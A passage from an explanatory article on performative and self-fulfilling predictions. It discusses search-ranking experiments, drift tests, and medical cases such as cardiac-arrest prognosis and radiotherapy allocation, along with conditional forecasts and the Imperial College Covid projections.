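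The often-cited distortion of 66% combines the effects of several changes. It compares a page where a result comes first with nothing above it to a page where the same result comes second, below advertisements and a shopping box. It also covers only the 3.2% of searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, or roughly 1,500 clicks divided among seven arrangements. For most searches, the 44% loss from a simple swap is the better guide.

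In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned from clicks alone, its data could therefore support several different rankings, much as the police program's data supported its patrols. But the top result in Google's usual ranking attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there, so that ranking was not arbitrary.

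Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users. They note that the European Commission reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom for a two-place drop, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. Their estimates also assume that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next, so they kept their changes small. A Bing experiment connected with the Commission's case had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

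### Telling the model's effects from other changes

An organisation that notices its data changing may want to know whether its own model is responsible. Standard software for detecting such drift can't determine this. One common type raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, so it can miss a self-fulfilling prediction, which may reduce errors.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test called CheckerBoard. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern and then keeps reversing the pattern:

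- Divide the cases into groups by one feature, such as applicants' income, and give everyone in a group the same prediction. For example, approve all loans in one income band and refuse all loans in the next.
- After a set number of cases, swap the predictions, and continue to alternate.
- In each period, check whether cases of a given type have become more or less common between the start and the end. Then use a statistical test to compare periods in which their predictions were right with periods in which they were wrong.

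If approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications should rise in whichever band is getting approvals. A recession may also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse each time the bank swaps its predictions. The test therefore detects changes in which cases arrive, whereas predicting from predictions assumes that this mix stays the same.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It usually detected strong feedback but missed weak feedback when the periods were short. When there was no feedback, it falsely detected some in up to 20% of runs, even though they had set the significance level at 1%. It worked almost perfectly on two real data sets, one about loans and one about drinking water, to which they had added artificial feedback. It failed completely on a third, about credit card fraud, because only 0.17% of the transactions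 were fraudulent.

The test can do a lot of harm, because the organisation has to make some predictions that it knows are wrong. A bank would have to approve bad loans and refuse good ones, and a hospital could hardly use the test at all. Mixing the pattern with the model's normal predictions reduces the harm but makes feedback harder to detect. Once a model is performatively stable, there is no drift left to find, even if the model is still shaping every outcome. An organisation would therefore have to run the test soon after release, before it has much reason to suspect a problem.

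### Reactions that past data cannot show

A forecaster may need to know how people would react to a forecast that nobody has issued before. In the town that closes its schools when the forecast reaches 35%, suppose the health office had varied its forecasts at random between 20% and 30% over many winters. Each time, 60% of residents would have caught the disease. The first forecast of 35% would cut infections to 20%, but an analyst who had only the earlier data would conclude that forecasts have no effect. More data from the lower range would not reveal the effect, although asking the head teachers when they would close their schools might.

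People may also learn from the forecasts, or from the experiment itself. If teachers discover that some risk labels are random, they may stop acting on any of them, and the researchers will then measure the effect of a label that nobody trusts. Otherwise, the researchers measure the effect of a trusted label, but teachers may lose that trust after years of random errors. Similarly, Powermeter measured how people respond to occasional swaps of results on a search engine they rely on. If Google permanently put worse results first, some users might scroll further down or switch to another search engine.

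A small experiment can also miss what happens when everyone's predictions change at once. If a counsellor has time for ten pupils, moving one pupil onto the high-risk list may get that pupil help that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If a hundred more pupils were added to the list, most of them would get no extra help. The Wisconsin estimate comes from a system that labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk, so the state can't infer from it what would happen if half of all pupils got the same warning.

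## Can a prediction be accurate and still do harm?

A prediction can be accurate and still do harm if it helps cause the bad outcome it describes. When a forecast of failure leads someone to withhold help, for example, failure becomes more likely. Tests of accuracy can't detect this harm because they compare the forecast with what happened, not with what would have happened without it. Accounting for people's reactions or retraining the model doesn't solve the problem either, because those methods make forecasts more accurate, and a self-fulfilling forecast is already accurate.

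### Asthma and pneumonia

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses two cases in which accurate predictions lead to bad decisions. One comes from a 1997 study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. It gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk than others, although asthma is also a lung disease. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the care worked. If doctors had used the model to admit only high-risk patients, they would have sent the asthmatics home, where more of them would have died.

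The low-risk prediction was correct for asthmatics who received intensive care, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. Nobody had treated patients badly or made a statistical mistake. The harm would at least have become visible after the model's release, because more "low-risk" patients would have died than predicted.

A forecaster could try to prevent that error by building in the doctors' reaction. Zezulka and Genin argue that the forecaster would then have to predict a middling risk for asthmatics, and that this prediction would come true because their care got worse. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. Doctors admit nobody with a forecast of 5%, everybody with a forecast of 25%, and a steadily rising share in between. A forecast of y then leads to a death rate of 30% − y. The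 only accurate forecast is 15%, at which doctors admit half the asthmatics and 15% die, three times the death rate before the hospital had a model.

In this example, an accurate forecast could keep deaths at 5% only if doctors admitted every asthmatic with a forecast of 5%. The argument assumes that doctors rely on the forecast alone, so it is weaker in a hospital where they know why asthmatics used to do well and can override the model.

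### Jobseekers and training

The other case is based on an Austrian system that predicts which newly unemployed people will be out of work for a long time. Caseworkers use the scores to allocate a limited number of training places. Some policymakers want to reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk, because they think those at high risk won't benefit. Others want to prioritize the people at highest risk.

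Suppose there are 100 people in each group and 100 training places. Training cuts long-term unemployment from 60% to 45% in the high-risk group, and from 35% to 30% in the moderate-risk group. If the moderate-risk group gets the places, 90 people become long-term unemployed. If the high-risk group gets them, 80 do. Under the worse policy, forecasts of 60% and 30% come true every year, and the records contain no evidence that the other policy would leave ten fewer people long-term unemployed.

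In earlier work with Swiss administrative data, Zezulka and Genin found a similar pattern. High-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most from them. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising long-term unemployment overall. If these estimates are right, the two groups of policymakers had less reason to disagree than they thought, but they could not have learned this from accurate risk scores. A score of 60% doesn't show whether a person needs help urgently or is beyond help, so caseworkers can interpret it either way.

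Zezulka and Genin consider this kind of case more insidious than the pneumonia case, because people may take the accurate forecasts as evidence that things could not have gone differently. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, add that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for such forecasts. The familiar principle in the philosophy of science that scientists should weigh the consequences of being wrong doesn't help either, because the forecast of 60% isn't wrong.

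### When better performance is a bad sign

Hospitals often judge a model by its discrimination, how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

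van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients without its AUC falling. In their main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it was helping.

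The numbers in the table are invented. There are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones. The centre treats patients with a forecast above 50%.

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: forecast and survival | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
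| Fast-growing: forecast and survival | 40%, 40% | 40%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Survivors out of 200 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Using the model leads to 20 more deaths, yet the AUC rises and the squared error falls. The only warning is that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 40%. If the centre refits the model to the new data, even that warning disappears. The refitted model is calibrated and has the lowest error of the three columns, but using it still denies the same patients radiotherapy.

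#### Conditions for harm

van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one of them. It harms that group if doctors stop a treatment that was helping, or start one that makes the patients worse. The model's accuracy on old data plays no part in these conditions, so good results in a validation study don't show that it is safe to use.

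They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, even if its exact forecasts don't come true. Such a model isn't always harmful. The AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart, which can happen because the better-off group improves or because the worse-off group declines. To know which, one has to know whom doctors treated before:

| Treated before | Treated under the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
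|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers many preventive drugs. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another would have a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. Both groups now have a risk of 20%, so the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.5. But using the model prevents 20 heart attacks in every 100 high-risk patients.

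#### Calibrated before and after

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after its release, using it has changed no group's outcomes. In each group, the forecast equals the survival rate before release and also the survival rate afterwards, so the two rates must be the same. Either doctors treat that group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to it. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, although it could still tell patients what to expect.

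A calibrated model can still do harm. The refitted model in the cancer example is calibrated before and after its own release, and releasing it changes nothing because patients had already lost the treatment under the earlier model. The proof also assumes that there are only two groups, each with its own forecast. A model that gives many different patients the same forecast can stay calibrated while some of them do better and others do worse.

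In simulations, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUC even when treatment effects were moderate, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how many hospitals use such models, but doctors do sometimes use predictions to decide on treatment. For example, van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

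A rule can also become harmful after a hospital adopts it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If the device later became good enough to save the excluded patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

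Someone whose heart has stopped and started again may remain in a coma because the brain went without oxygen. Doctors try to predict whether the patient will wake. If the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then almost always dies. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death among patients receiving care after resuscitation.

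*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities when doctors predict that a patient will die, remove the ventilator, and the patient dies. The patient may have been going to die anyway, in which case the prediction changed only how death came about. Or the patient might otherwise have recovered, in which case the prediction changed the outcome. Doctors see the patient die in both cases, so they can't learn from their mistakes. An exception is a patient who unexpectedly keeps breathing without the ventilator.

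This makes published error rates hard to interpret. Suppose a test gives a bad result for 100 patients, ten of whom would have woken with longer support. If doctors withdraw support from all 100 and they die, the test appears to have produced no false positives. European guidelines require at least two bad results from a set of six tests, which should reduce real mistakes. But Maciel, Busl and Elmer (2024), in *Death Foretold*, still worry about self-fulfilling prophecies after a study of the guidelines' method found a false-positive rate of 0%. Both an excellent test and a test that doctors always act on could produce that figure.

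#### How many patients might have recovered?

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate what would have happened with continued treatment. Of the 2,391 comatose patients studied at one centre, 620 woke and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died, and it is unknown whether they could have recovered. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after doctors had limited their treatment.

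Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these deaths in groups of three or four. In 64% of cases, at least one specialist put the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital at 1% or more. In 16%, everyone in the group did. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 14% of cases. The study therefore shows that specialists often could not agree to rule out recovery, not that most of these patients would have recovered.

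The specialists may also be wrong in their estimates. They knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where forecasts of a poor outcome are self-fulfilling. They gave high chances of recovery to 30 patients who had recovered, but their estimates for the patients who died cannot be checked this way.

#### How studies try to avoid the problem

The simplest precaution is to wait. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, between 64% and 88% of patients who wake, and who were not treated with cooling, do so within 72 hours of their heart restarting. Waiting that long avoids many mistakes but not all. In *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (2026), a third of all patients with a good outcome were in deep coma for the first 48 hours and began to recover only after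 72. Doctors also don't always wait that long. In the 2025 study by Elmer and colleagues, a quarter of withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological outlook took place within about 37 hours.

Researchers can also hide test results from the doctors treating the patient, as a Norwegian team did in *Late awakening, prognostic factors and long-term outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2020). A hidden result can't directly influence the decision to withdraw life support, but doctors still examine the patient and form their own view, which may agree with the hidden test. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)* describes a weaker precaution, in which the physician who makes the forecast doesn't know which sedation the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal. This helps keep the comparison of sedation methods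 fair, but doctors may still withdraw life support after a poor forecast.

Some studies come from places where law, religion or custom rules out withdrawing treatment. They come closest to showing what happens when treatment continues, but Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

Other approaches use statistics to account for patients whose support doctors withdrew. Leaving these patients out produces an unrepresentative group. Counting them all as possible recoveries means the share of good outcomes in the 2025 study could be anywhere from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful. *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,254 patients to compare two models, one that treated the outcome after withdrawal as unknown and one that counted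 those patients as having failed to wake. The second model predicted a lower chance of waking for patients who were likely to have their support withdrawn. But a model that treats the outcome as unknown can overestimate the chance of waking if doctors withdrew support from patients who were sicker than their records show.

These methods all reduce the bias without removing it. We still lack evidence of what happens to patients with a poor forecast who receive full treatment for long enough. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* explains that collecting this evidence from everyone would leave some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

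### Which tests would reveal the harm?

Accuracy still matters. Inaccurate predictions can also be self-fulfilling, and an accurate forecast of a death that nobody can prevent may spare a patient pointless treatment. Zezulka and Genin want accurate predictions of what would follow from each possible decision. The cancer centre knew how long its patients lived with radiotherapy, but it was wrong to decide who should go without it when it didn't know how long they would then live.

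The best test, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, is a trial that randomly gives some doctors or care teams access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the others. In the cancer example, 50% of patients would survive if their doctors didn't have the model and 40% if they did, so the trial would reveal the harm even though the model's AUC had improved. Researchers should also report results for separate groups of patients, because gains in one group can hide losses in another when the results are averaged.

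If a trial isn't possible, a hospital can compare who receives treatment and how each group fares before and after the model's release. The cancer centre would see that patients with fast-growing tumours had stopped receiving radiotherapy and that their survival had halved. This is less reliable than a trial because other treatments or policies may have changed at the same time. A loss of calibration is also worth investigating before anyone refits the model, because refitting can erase the evidence.

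van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance, which would miss this kind of harm. Even a randomised trial has a limit in intensive care. If doctors without the model already withdraw support on the strength of their own pessimistic forecasts, the trial shows whether the model does more harm than they do, not how many of their patients could have recovered.

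## Is it better to predict what would follow from each possible action?

It is better when a prediction affects the outcome only through someone's choice, such as a doctor's choice of treatment. The forecaster then predicts what will happen under each treatment, and these predictions can all stay true whichever one the doctor chooses. The approach works less well for a bank run, where announcing the prediction can itself frighten depositors. It also requires more data than an ordinary forecast, and part of the prediction is hard to check because nobody sees what the rejected action would have led to.

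### One score for different patients

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will have a serious complication, and a treatment might prevent it. There are four groups of 100 patients, with these invented risks:

| Group | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Share now treated | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | All | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% | Half | 30% |
| C | 40% | 20% | Half | 30% |
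| D | 30% | 10% | None | 30% |

The score is accurate for every group, because 30% of each group have the complication under the hospital's current practices. But if doctors decided that 30% was low enough to stop treating group A, its complications would double. Treatment does nothing for group B and would help group D a lot. If the 50 treatments that now go to group B went to group D instead, ten fewer patients would have the complication, but doctors can't see this from the scores because they are the same for both groups.

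Statisticians call the outcomes with and without treatment potential outcomes. Write Y₁ for what would happen to a patient with the treatment and Y₀ for what would happen without it. Only one of the two ever occurs. If D is 1 for patients who get the treatment and 0 for the others, the hospital records

Y = Y₁D + Y₀(1 − D).

An ordinary risk score estimates this mixture, so it depends on whom doctors have been treating as well as on how ill the patients are. A counterfactual prediction estimates Y₀ and Y₁ separately.

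Zezulka and Genin think that ordinary scores do harm mainly because people misread them. A patient's risk score gives the risk if doctors proceed as usual, which is useful to an insurer but not to someone deciding whether to proceed as usual. People could misread "this patient is at high risk" as "at high risk whatever you do" or "at high risk unless you intervene", and the jobseekers' scores are open to the same misreadings. In the pneumonia case, people could take "low risk with the usual intensive care" to mean "low risk whatever you do".

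Not every decision needs a counterfactual prediction. A weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because taking one doesn't change the weather. Some philosophers therefore recommend ordinary forecasts where counterfactual ones are too difficult. Treating the people at highest risk can also work well if they benefit most. But Sharma and Wilder, whom Zezulka and Genin cite, analysed randomised trials and argue that the benefit often doesn't rise steadily with risk.

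### Predictions for people who disagree

Zezulka and Genin propose two standards for predictions that help allocate public services. A prediction is *decision-supportive* if a person can use it to judge the available options by her own goals and values. It is *discourse-supportive* if everyone in a discussion can use it to judge the options by their own goals and by one another's.

They illustrate the difference with two caseworkers, Doris and Harry, who disagree about whether to send a jobseeker called Wallace on a training course with a hundred places. Doris wants to help the neediest people, and Harry wants the places to go where they make the most difference. Some machine-learning methods skip the prediction and recommend whom to choose for a given goal. Such a method could give Doris a list of the hundred neediest jobseekers and Harry a list of the hundred who would benefit most. Each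 list supports its user's decisions, but if Wallace is only on Doris's, they can't tell how much the course would help him or how far he is from a place on Harry's.

Suppose they learn instead that Wallace's risk of long-term unemployment is 70% without the course and 50% with it, and that the course would lower the risk of the last person on Harry's list by 21 percentage points. Harry can now see that, by his own standard, Wallace would benefit almost as much as that person. But if the course would lower Wallace's risk only to 69%, Doris can see that she will have trouble defending her choice to Harry.

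Zezulka and Genin argue that accurate counterfactual predictions meet both standards, and that Kim and Perdomo's omnipredictor does too because it estimates each person's outcome under each decision. Such predictions don't remove disagreements about values. If another jobseeker has better prospects than Wallace but would gain twice as much from the course, Doris and Harry would agree on what each choice would do but may still want different things.

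The forecaster still influences the discussion by choosing which actions to include. If the agency predicts outcomes only with and without the course, nobody learns whether a wage subsidy would do more. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that statistical methods have difficulty with actions nobody has tried.

### Forecasts and projections

Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, a forecast is an unconditional statement about what to expect, while a scenario projection describes what would happen under certain conditions, usually without saying how likely those conditions are. Not everyone uses the terms this way. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (2024), a modeller describing the work of British government advisers used "projection" for an extrapolation in which conditions stay the same, and "scenario" for one in which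 they change.

In 2022, the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard based an argument about scientists' duties on this distinction. As Ortmann recounts, they argued that scientists who offer true projections, such as "if you enact this policy, the number of cases will be such and such", leave the decision to others. Such a projection may not be performative in the sense that causes trouble. If a doctor tells a patient "you will live longer if you exercise", the patient may start exercising, but that doesn't change whether the statement is true.

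Forecasts and conditional projections need different tests. Winsberg gives the example of a hospital that needs a forecast of how many intensive care beds it will use. A government choosing between public health measures needs projections. Schroeder (2021) argues that critics of an early American COVID-19 model mistook its conditional projection of 60,000 deaths for a forecast.

A projection is hard to test if it leads governments to avoid the policy it describes. Winsberg suggests looking for places that came close to following that policy. He compared projections from Imperial College London's models, and from a closely related model, with what happened in places that took relatively mild measures, such as Sweden and Florida. He concluded that the models had been too pessimistic. The models' defenders reply that the projection without control measures also assumed that people wouldn't change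 their behaviour on their own, which was true nowhere. Winsberg accepts the point but calls it "extremely convenient".

### When a conditional forecast can be correct

In the earlier example, a town closes its schools if the forecast reaches 35%. Infections reach 60% if the schools stay open and 20% if they close, so no single forecast comes true. But the health office could publish both figures, and the one for the action the town takes would come true.

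Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. An ordinary forecast is correct if F = P(Y | do(F)), which is the fixed-point condition again, with "do(F)" meaning that someone publishes F. A conditional forecast gives probabilities for each action a. It is correct if, for every a,

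F(Y | A = a) = P(Y | A = a, do(F)).

The forecast still appears on both sides, so there may be no solution. The problem disappears if the outcome of each action doesn't depend on what the forecaster published:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. If it holds, exactly one conditional forecast, P(Y | A), is correct, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how people will react to it. The health office could publish 60% and 20% without knowing that the town closes its schools at 35%.

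Their first theorem is about a forecaster who knows which things affect which others, but not how. This forecaster can only be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if the conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. If a route stays open, people might react to the forecast in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong. A correct forecast may still exist, but the forecaster would need to know more about the reaction to be sure.

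Suppose the forecast "60% if the schools stay open" frightens some residents into staying at home. The schools stay open, but only 45% of residents catch the disease, so the forecast is wrong. The office could add a condition and publish "60% if the schools stay open and nobody takes other precautions". This blocks the second route, much as the proviso in the Imperial College projection did. But the new forecast is less useful to the town's officials, because they can keep the schools open but can't stop residents from taking precautions.

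#### The part that nobody can check

A conditional forecast can have a perfect record and still be wrong about actions that are never taken. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that has some chance of happening once it is published, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that have no chance of happening.

If the town always closes its schools after reading the two figures, 20% of residents catch the disease every winter, as predicted, and nobody sees what would have happened with the schools open. The office could have announced 90% for open schools instead of 60%, and its record would look just as good. But the figure for open schools persuades the town to close them, so a forecaster could mislead the town without ever making a visible error.

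#### Retraining without swings

Conditional forecasts can also prevent the swings that retraining sometimes causes. In the drug example from Liley and colleagues, the risk score alternated between 30% and 10%. A model that predicts 30% with the drug and 10% without it can stay the same whatever the doctors do.

Boeken and colleagues proved that under forecast-invariance, one round of retraining produces a correct model, and further rounds leave it unchanged. The model is also performatively optimal if we measure its error only by the gap between its forecasts and the true probabilities, because the forecaster then gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities, and that every action has some chance of happening whatever the forecast. The second assumption is needed because if doctors took every patient off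 the drug, new records would contain nobody from whom to estimate the 30%.

### The bank-run objection

Ortmann argues that publishing a conditional statement can make it false. Suppose an economist correctly announces that a run will start if 10% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money. If the economist keeps repeating this in public, depositors may become more nervous about what the others will do. Eventually, withdrawals by 5% might be enough to start a run.

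The doctor's patient can decide alone whether to exercise, but no single depositor can decide whether 10% of customers will withdraw their money. Each depositor acts on a guess about what the others will do, and the announcement can change those guesses. In the theorem's terms, the forecast can affect the run by a route that the condition "if 10% withdraw" doesn't block.

The economist could keep the statement true after announcing it by adding a condition, "if 10% withdraw and depositors are as calm as they are today", but it would be little help if the announcement upset depositors. The economist could also look for a threshold that stays correct once announced. If announcing 10% lowers the threshold to 5%, and announcing 5% lowers it to 4%, the economist is looking for a fixed point again and has to know how depositors will react.

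This is a thought experiment, and Ortmann gives no evidence that real announcements lower the threshold. He also leaves open whether epidemics are more like the bank or the doctor's patient. People kept their distance during the COVID-19 pandemic before governments told them to, so projections that depend only on government policy probably share some of the bank's problem. In an emergency there may also be no time to set out alternatives. Ortmann cites a report that epidemiologists occasionally switched from conditional recommendations to telling people what to do.

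Zezulka and Genin make a narrower claim about predictions that officials or doctors use to decide who gets help. They see two ways such a prediction could change the potential outcomes themselves. Staff who hear that a patient will do well in hospital might become complacent and give worse care, or a patient who overhears a bad prediction might be so alarmed that treatment works less well. They think neither is usually a problem if different people choose the treatment and give it, and if nobody shares the predictions carelessly. The first condition fails when the same doctor does both.

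### What the forecaster needs to know

The simplest way to estimate potential outcomes is a trial that assigns actions at random. To estimate them from ordinary records, a forecaster has to make several assumptions. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) lists the usual ones for a series of treatments. In simpler terms, and with the condition about the forecast itself added, they are:

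- **Known and well-defined actions.** The records must show who received which action, and the action must mean roughly the same thing each time. If "training" covers both a weekend course and a year's apprenticeship, a prediction for "training" describes neither.
- **No unmeasured common causes.** Nothing missing from the records may affect both the choice of action and the outcome.
- **Enough cases of each action.** Among people with similar histories, some must have received each action. If doctors send nearly every asthmatic with pneumonia to intensive care, their records contain little evidence about what happens to asthmatics at home, which is exactly what a doctor thinking of sending one home needs to know.
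- **No effect on other people.** One person's treatment must not change another's outcome. A training course may break this rule if its graduates compete for the same few jobs.
- **No other effect of the forecast.** The forecast must influence the outcome only through the action.

A good treatment can look harmful when the records leave out something that affects both who gets treated and who dies. Suppose there are 100 frail patients and 100 robust ones, and the records don't show who is frail. Treatment lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% for frail patients, and from 20% to 15% for robust ones. Doctors can see who is frail, and they treat 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the robust ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 27 die, compared with 24 of the 100 untreated patients. A model fitted to these records would predict a higher risk with treatment than without it, and adding records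 of more patients wouldn't correct the mistake.

If the records included frailty, analysts could compare treated and untreated patients within each group and get the right answer. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) calls the assumption behind this comparison conditional exchangeability. It means that, after accounting for the recorded differences, treated and untreated patients are alike in every other way that matters. Analysts can't check this from the records, so they have to rely on what they know about how doctors choose whom to treat.

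A hidden common cause also breaks forecast-invariance. Suppose a new forecast persuades the doctors to treat everyone. The death rate among treated patients falls from 27% to 22.5% because a larger share of them are now robust, even though the treatment works as before. A forecast of 27% for treated patients would therefore become wrong as soon as doctors acted on it.

### Predicting the effect of treatment in medicine

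Medical statisticians call this approach prediction under intervention. It is still unusual in some fields. According to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026), most available models for these diseases predict how patients will do under the care they already get.

Heart disease is one of the more developed examples. British doctors use a score called QRISK to help decide who should take statins. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A patient may want to know what this risk would be if they took statins, adopted a healthier lifestyle or changed nothing. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents models to answer such questions and applies them to the records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom.

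Running an ordinary model twice, once with a treatment and once without it, doesn't reliably show the treatment's effect. Sperrin and colleagues note that blood-pressure tablets often appear to raise risk in such models. One likely reason is that doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. The usual correction is to set the size of the effect in the model using other evidence, such as randomised trials.

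This correction causes the model to count the benefit of treatment twice at the patient's next visit. Suppose tablets cut a patient's risk by a fifth, entirely by lowering blood pressure from 140 to 130. At the first visit, the model gives a risk of 20% without tablets and 16% with them. The patient takes the tablets and returns with a blood pressure of 130. The model now lowers the risk to 16% because of the better blood pressure, and then by another fifth, to 12.8%, because the patient is on tablets. Using the blood pressure from before treatment, 140, for as long as the patient takes the tablets avoids this. The predicted risk then stays at 16%, as it was for treatment at the first visit.

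Changes in diet and exercise are harder to include, because routine records seldom show who made them. Sperrin and colleagues instead estimate how each change would affect risk factors such as blood pressure, and then how those would affect the risk of heart disease. They have to assume that a given drop in blood pressure brings the same benefit whether it comes from a tablet or from exercise, which they say needs further study. They also have to know which risk factors affect which others.

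Fixing the effects in advance made the predictions somewhat less accurate. Sperrin and colleagues therefore used an ordinary prediction model for a patient's risk at the first visit and a separate causal model for any later change in treatment or habits. The average gap between predicted and observed risk, their measure of calibration, fell from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.1.

An ordinary calibration test can't show whether the model is right about how patients would have fared under a treatment they didn't receive. Researchers planning a decision tool for advanced lung cancer note in *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score* that current tools for assessing prediction models aren't valid for counterfactual predictions, and they plan to use newer measures designed for them. When such measures rely on ordinary records, they too require assuming that no unmeasured cause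 affects both treatment and outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends data from randomised trials where possible, because this assumption may fail, or may hold in one hospital but not another.

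## Should scientists build the public's reaction into their forecasts?

Scientists should do this if they know enough about how people will react, because a forecast that ignores the reaction can be badly wrong. Epidemic models in which behaviour changes with the disease have sometimes forecast much better than models that hold behaviour fixed. Allowing for reactions to the forecast itself is harder, and scientists who do so are still responsible for the forecast's effects.

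### What Report 9 projected

Much of the philosophical debate is about one paper from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). Imperial College London published the paper, usually called Report 9, on 16 March 2020. It projected how the disease might spread in Great Britain and the United States, using a model that simulated individual people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The table gives results for Great Britain, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others.

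| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply |
| Mitigation: sick people isolate, their households quarantine, and over-70s reduce contacts | About 250,000 | At least 8 times the supply |
| Suppression: everyone reduces contacts, combined with other measures | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years | From a quarter of the supply to about twice the supply |

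The first scenario gave 2.2 million deaths for the United States. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely and thought people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. The figure of 510,000 deaths for Great Britain was therefore a conditional projection, not a forecast. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

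The other scenarios included changes in behaviour, but at fixed rates that didn't depend on how many people were dying. For example, half of households would comply with quarantine, and general social distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. In the suppression scenarios, the simulated government imposed distancing when new critical care cases passed a weekly limit and lifted it when they fell far enough, but neither the government nor the public responded to projections.

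### How the report may have changed the pandemic

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that Report 9 may have influenced events through scientific advisers, through the government and directly through the public.

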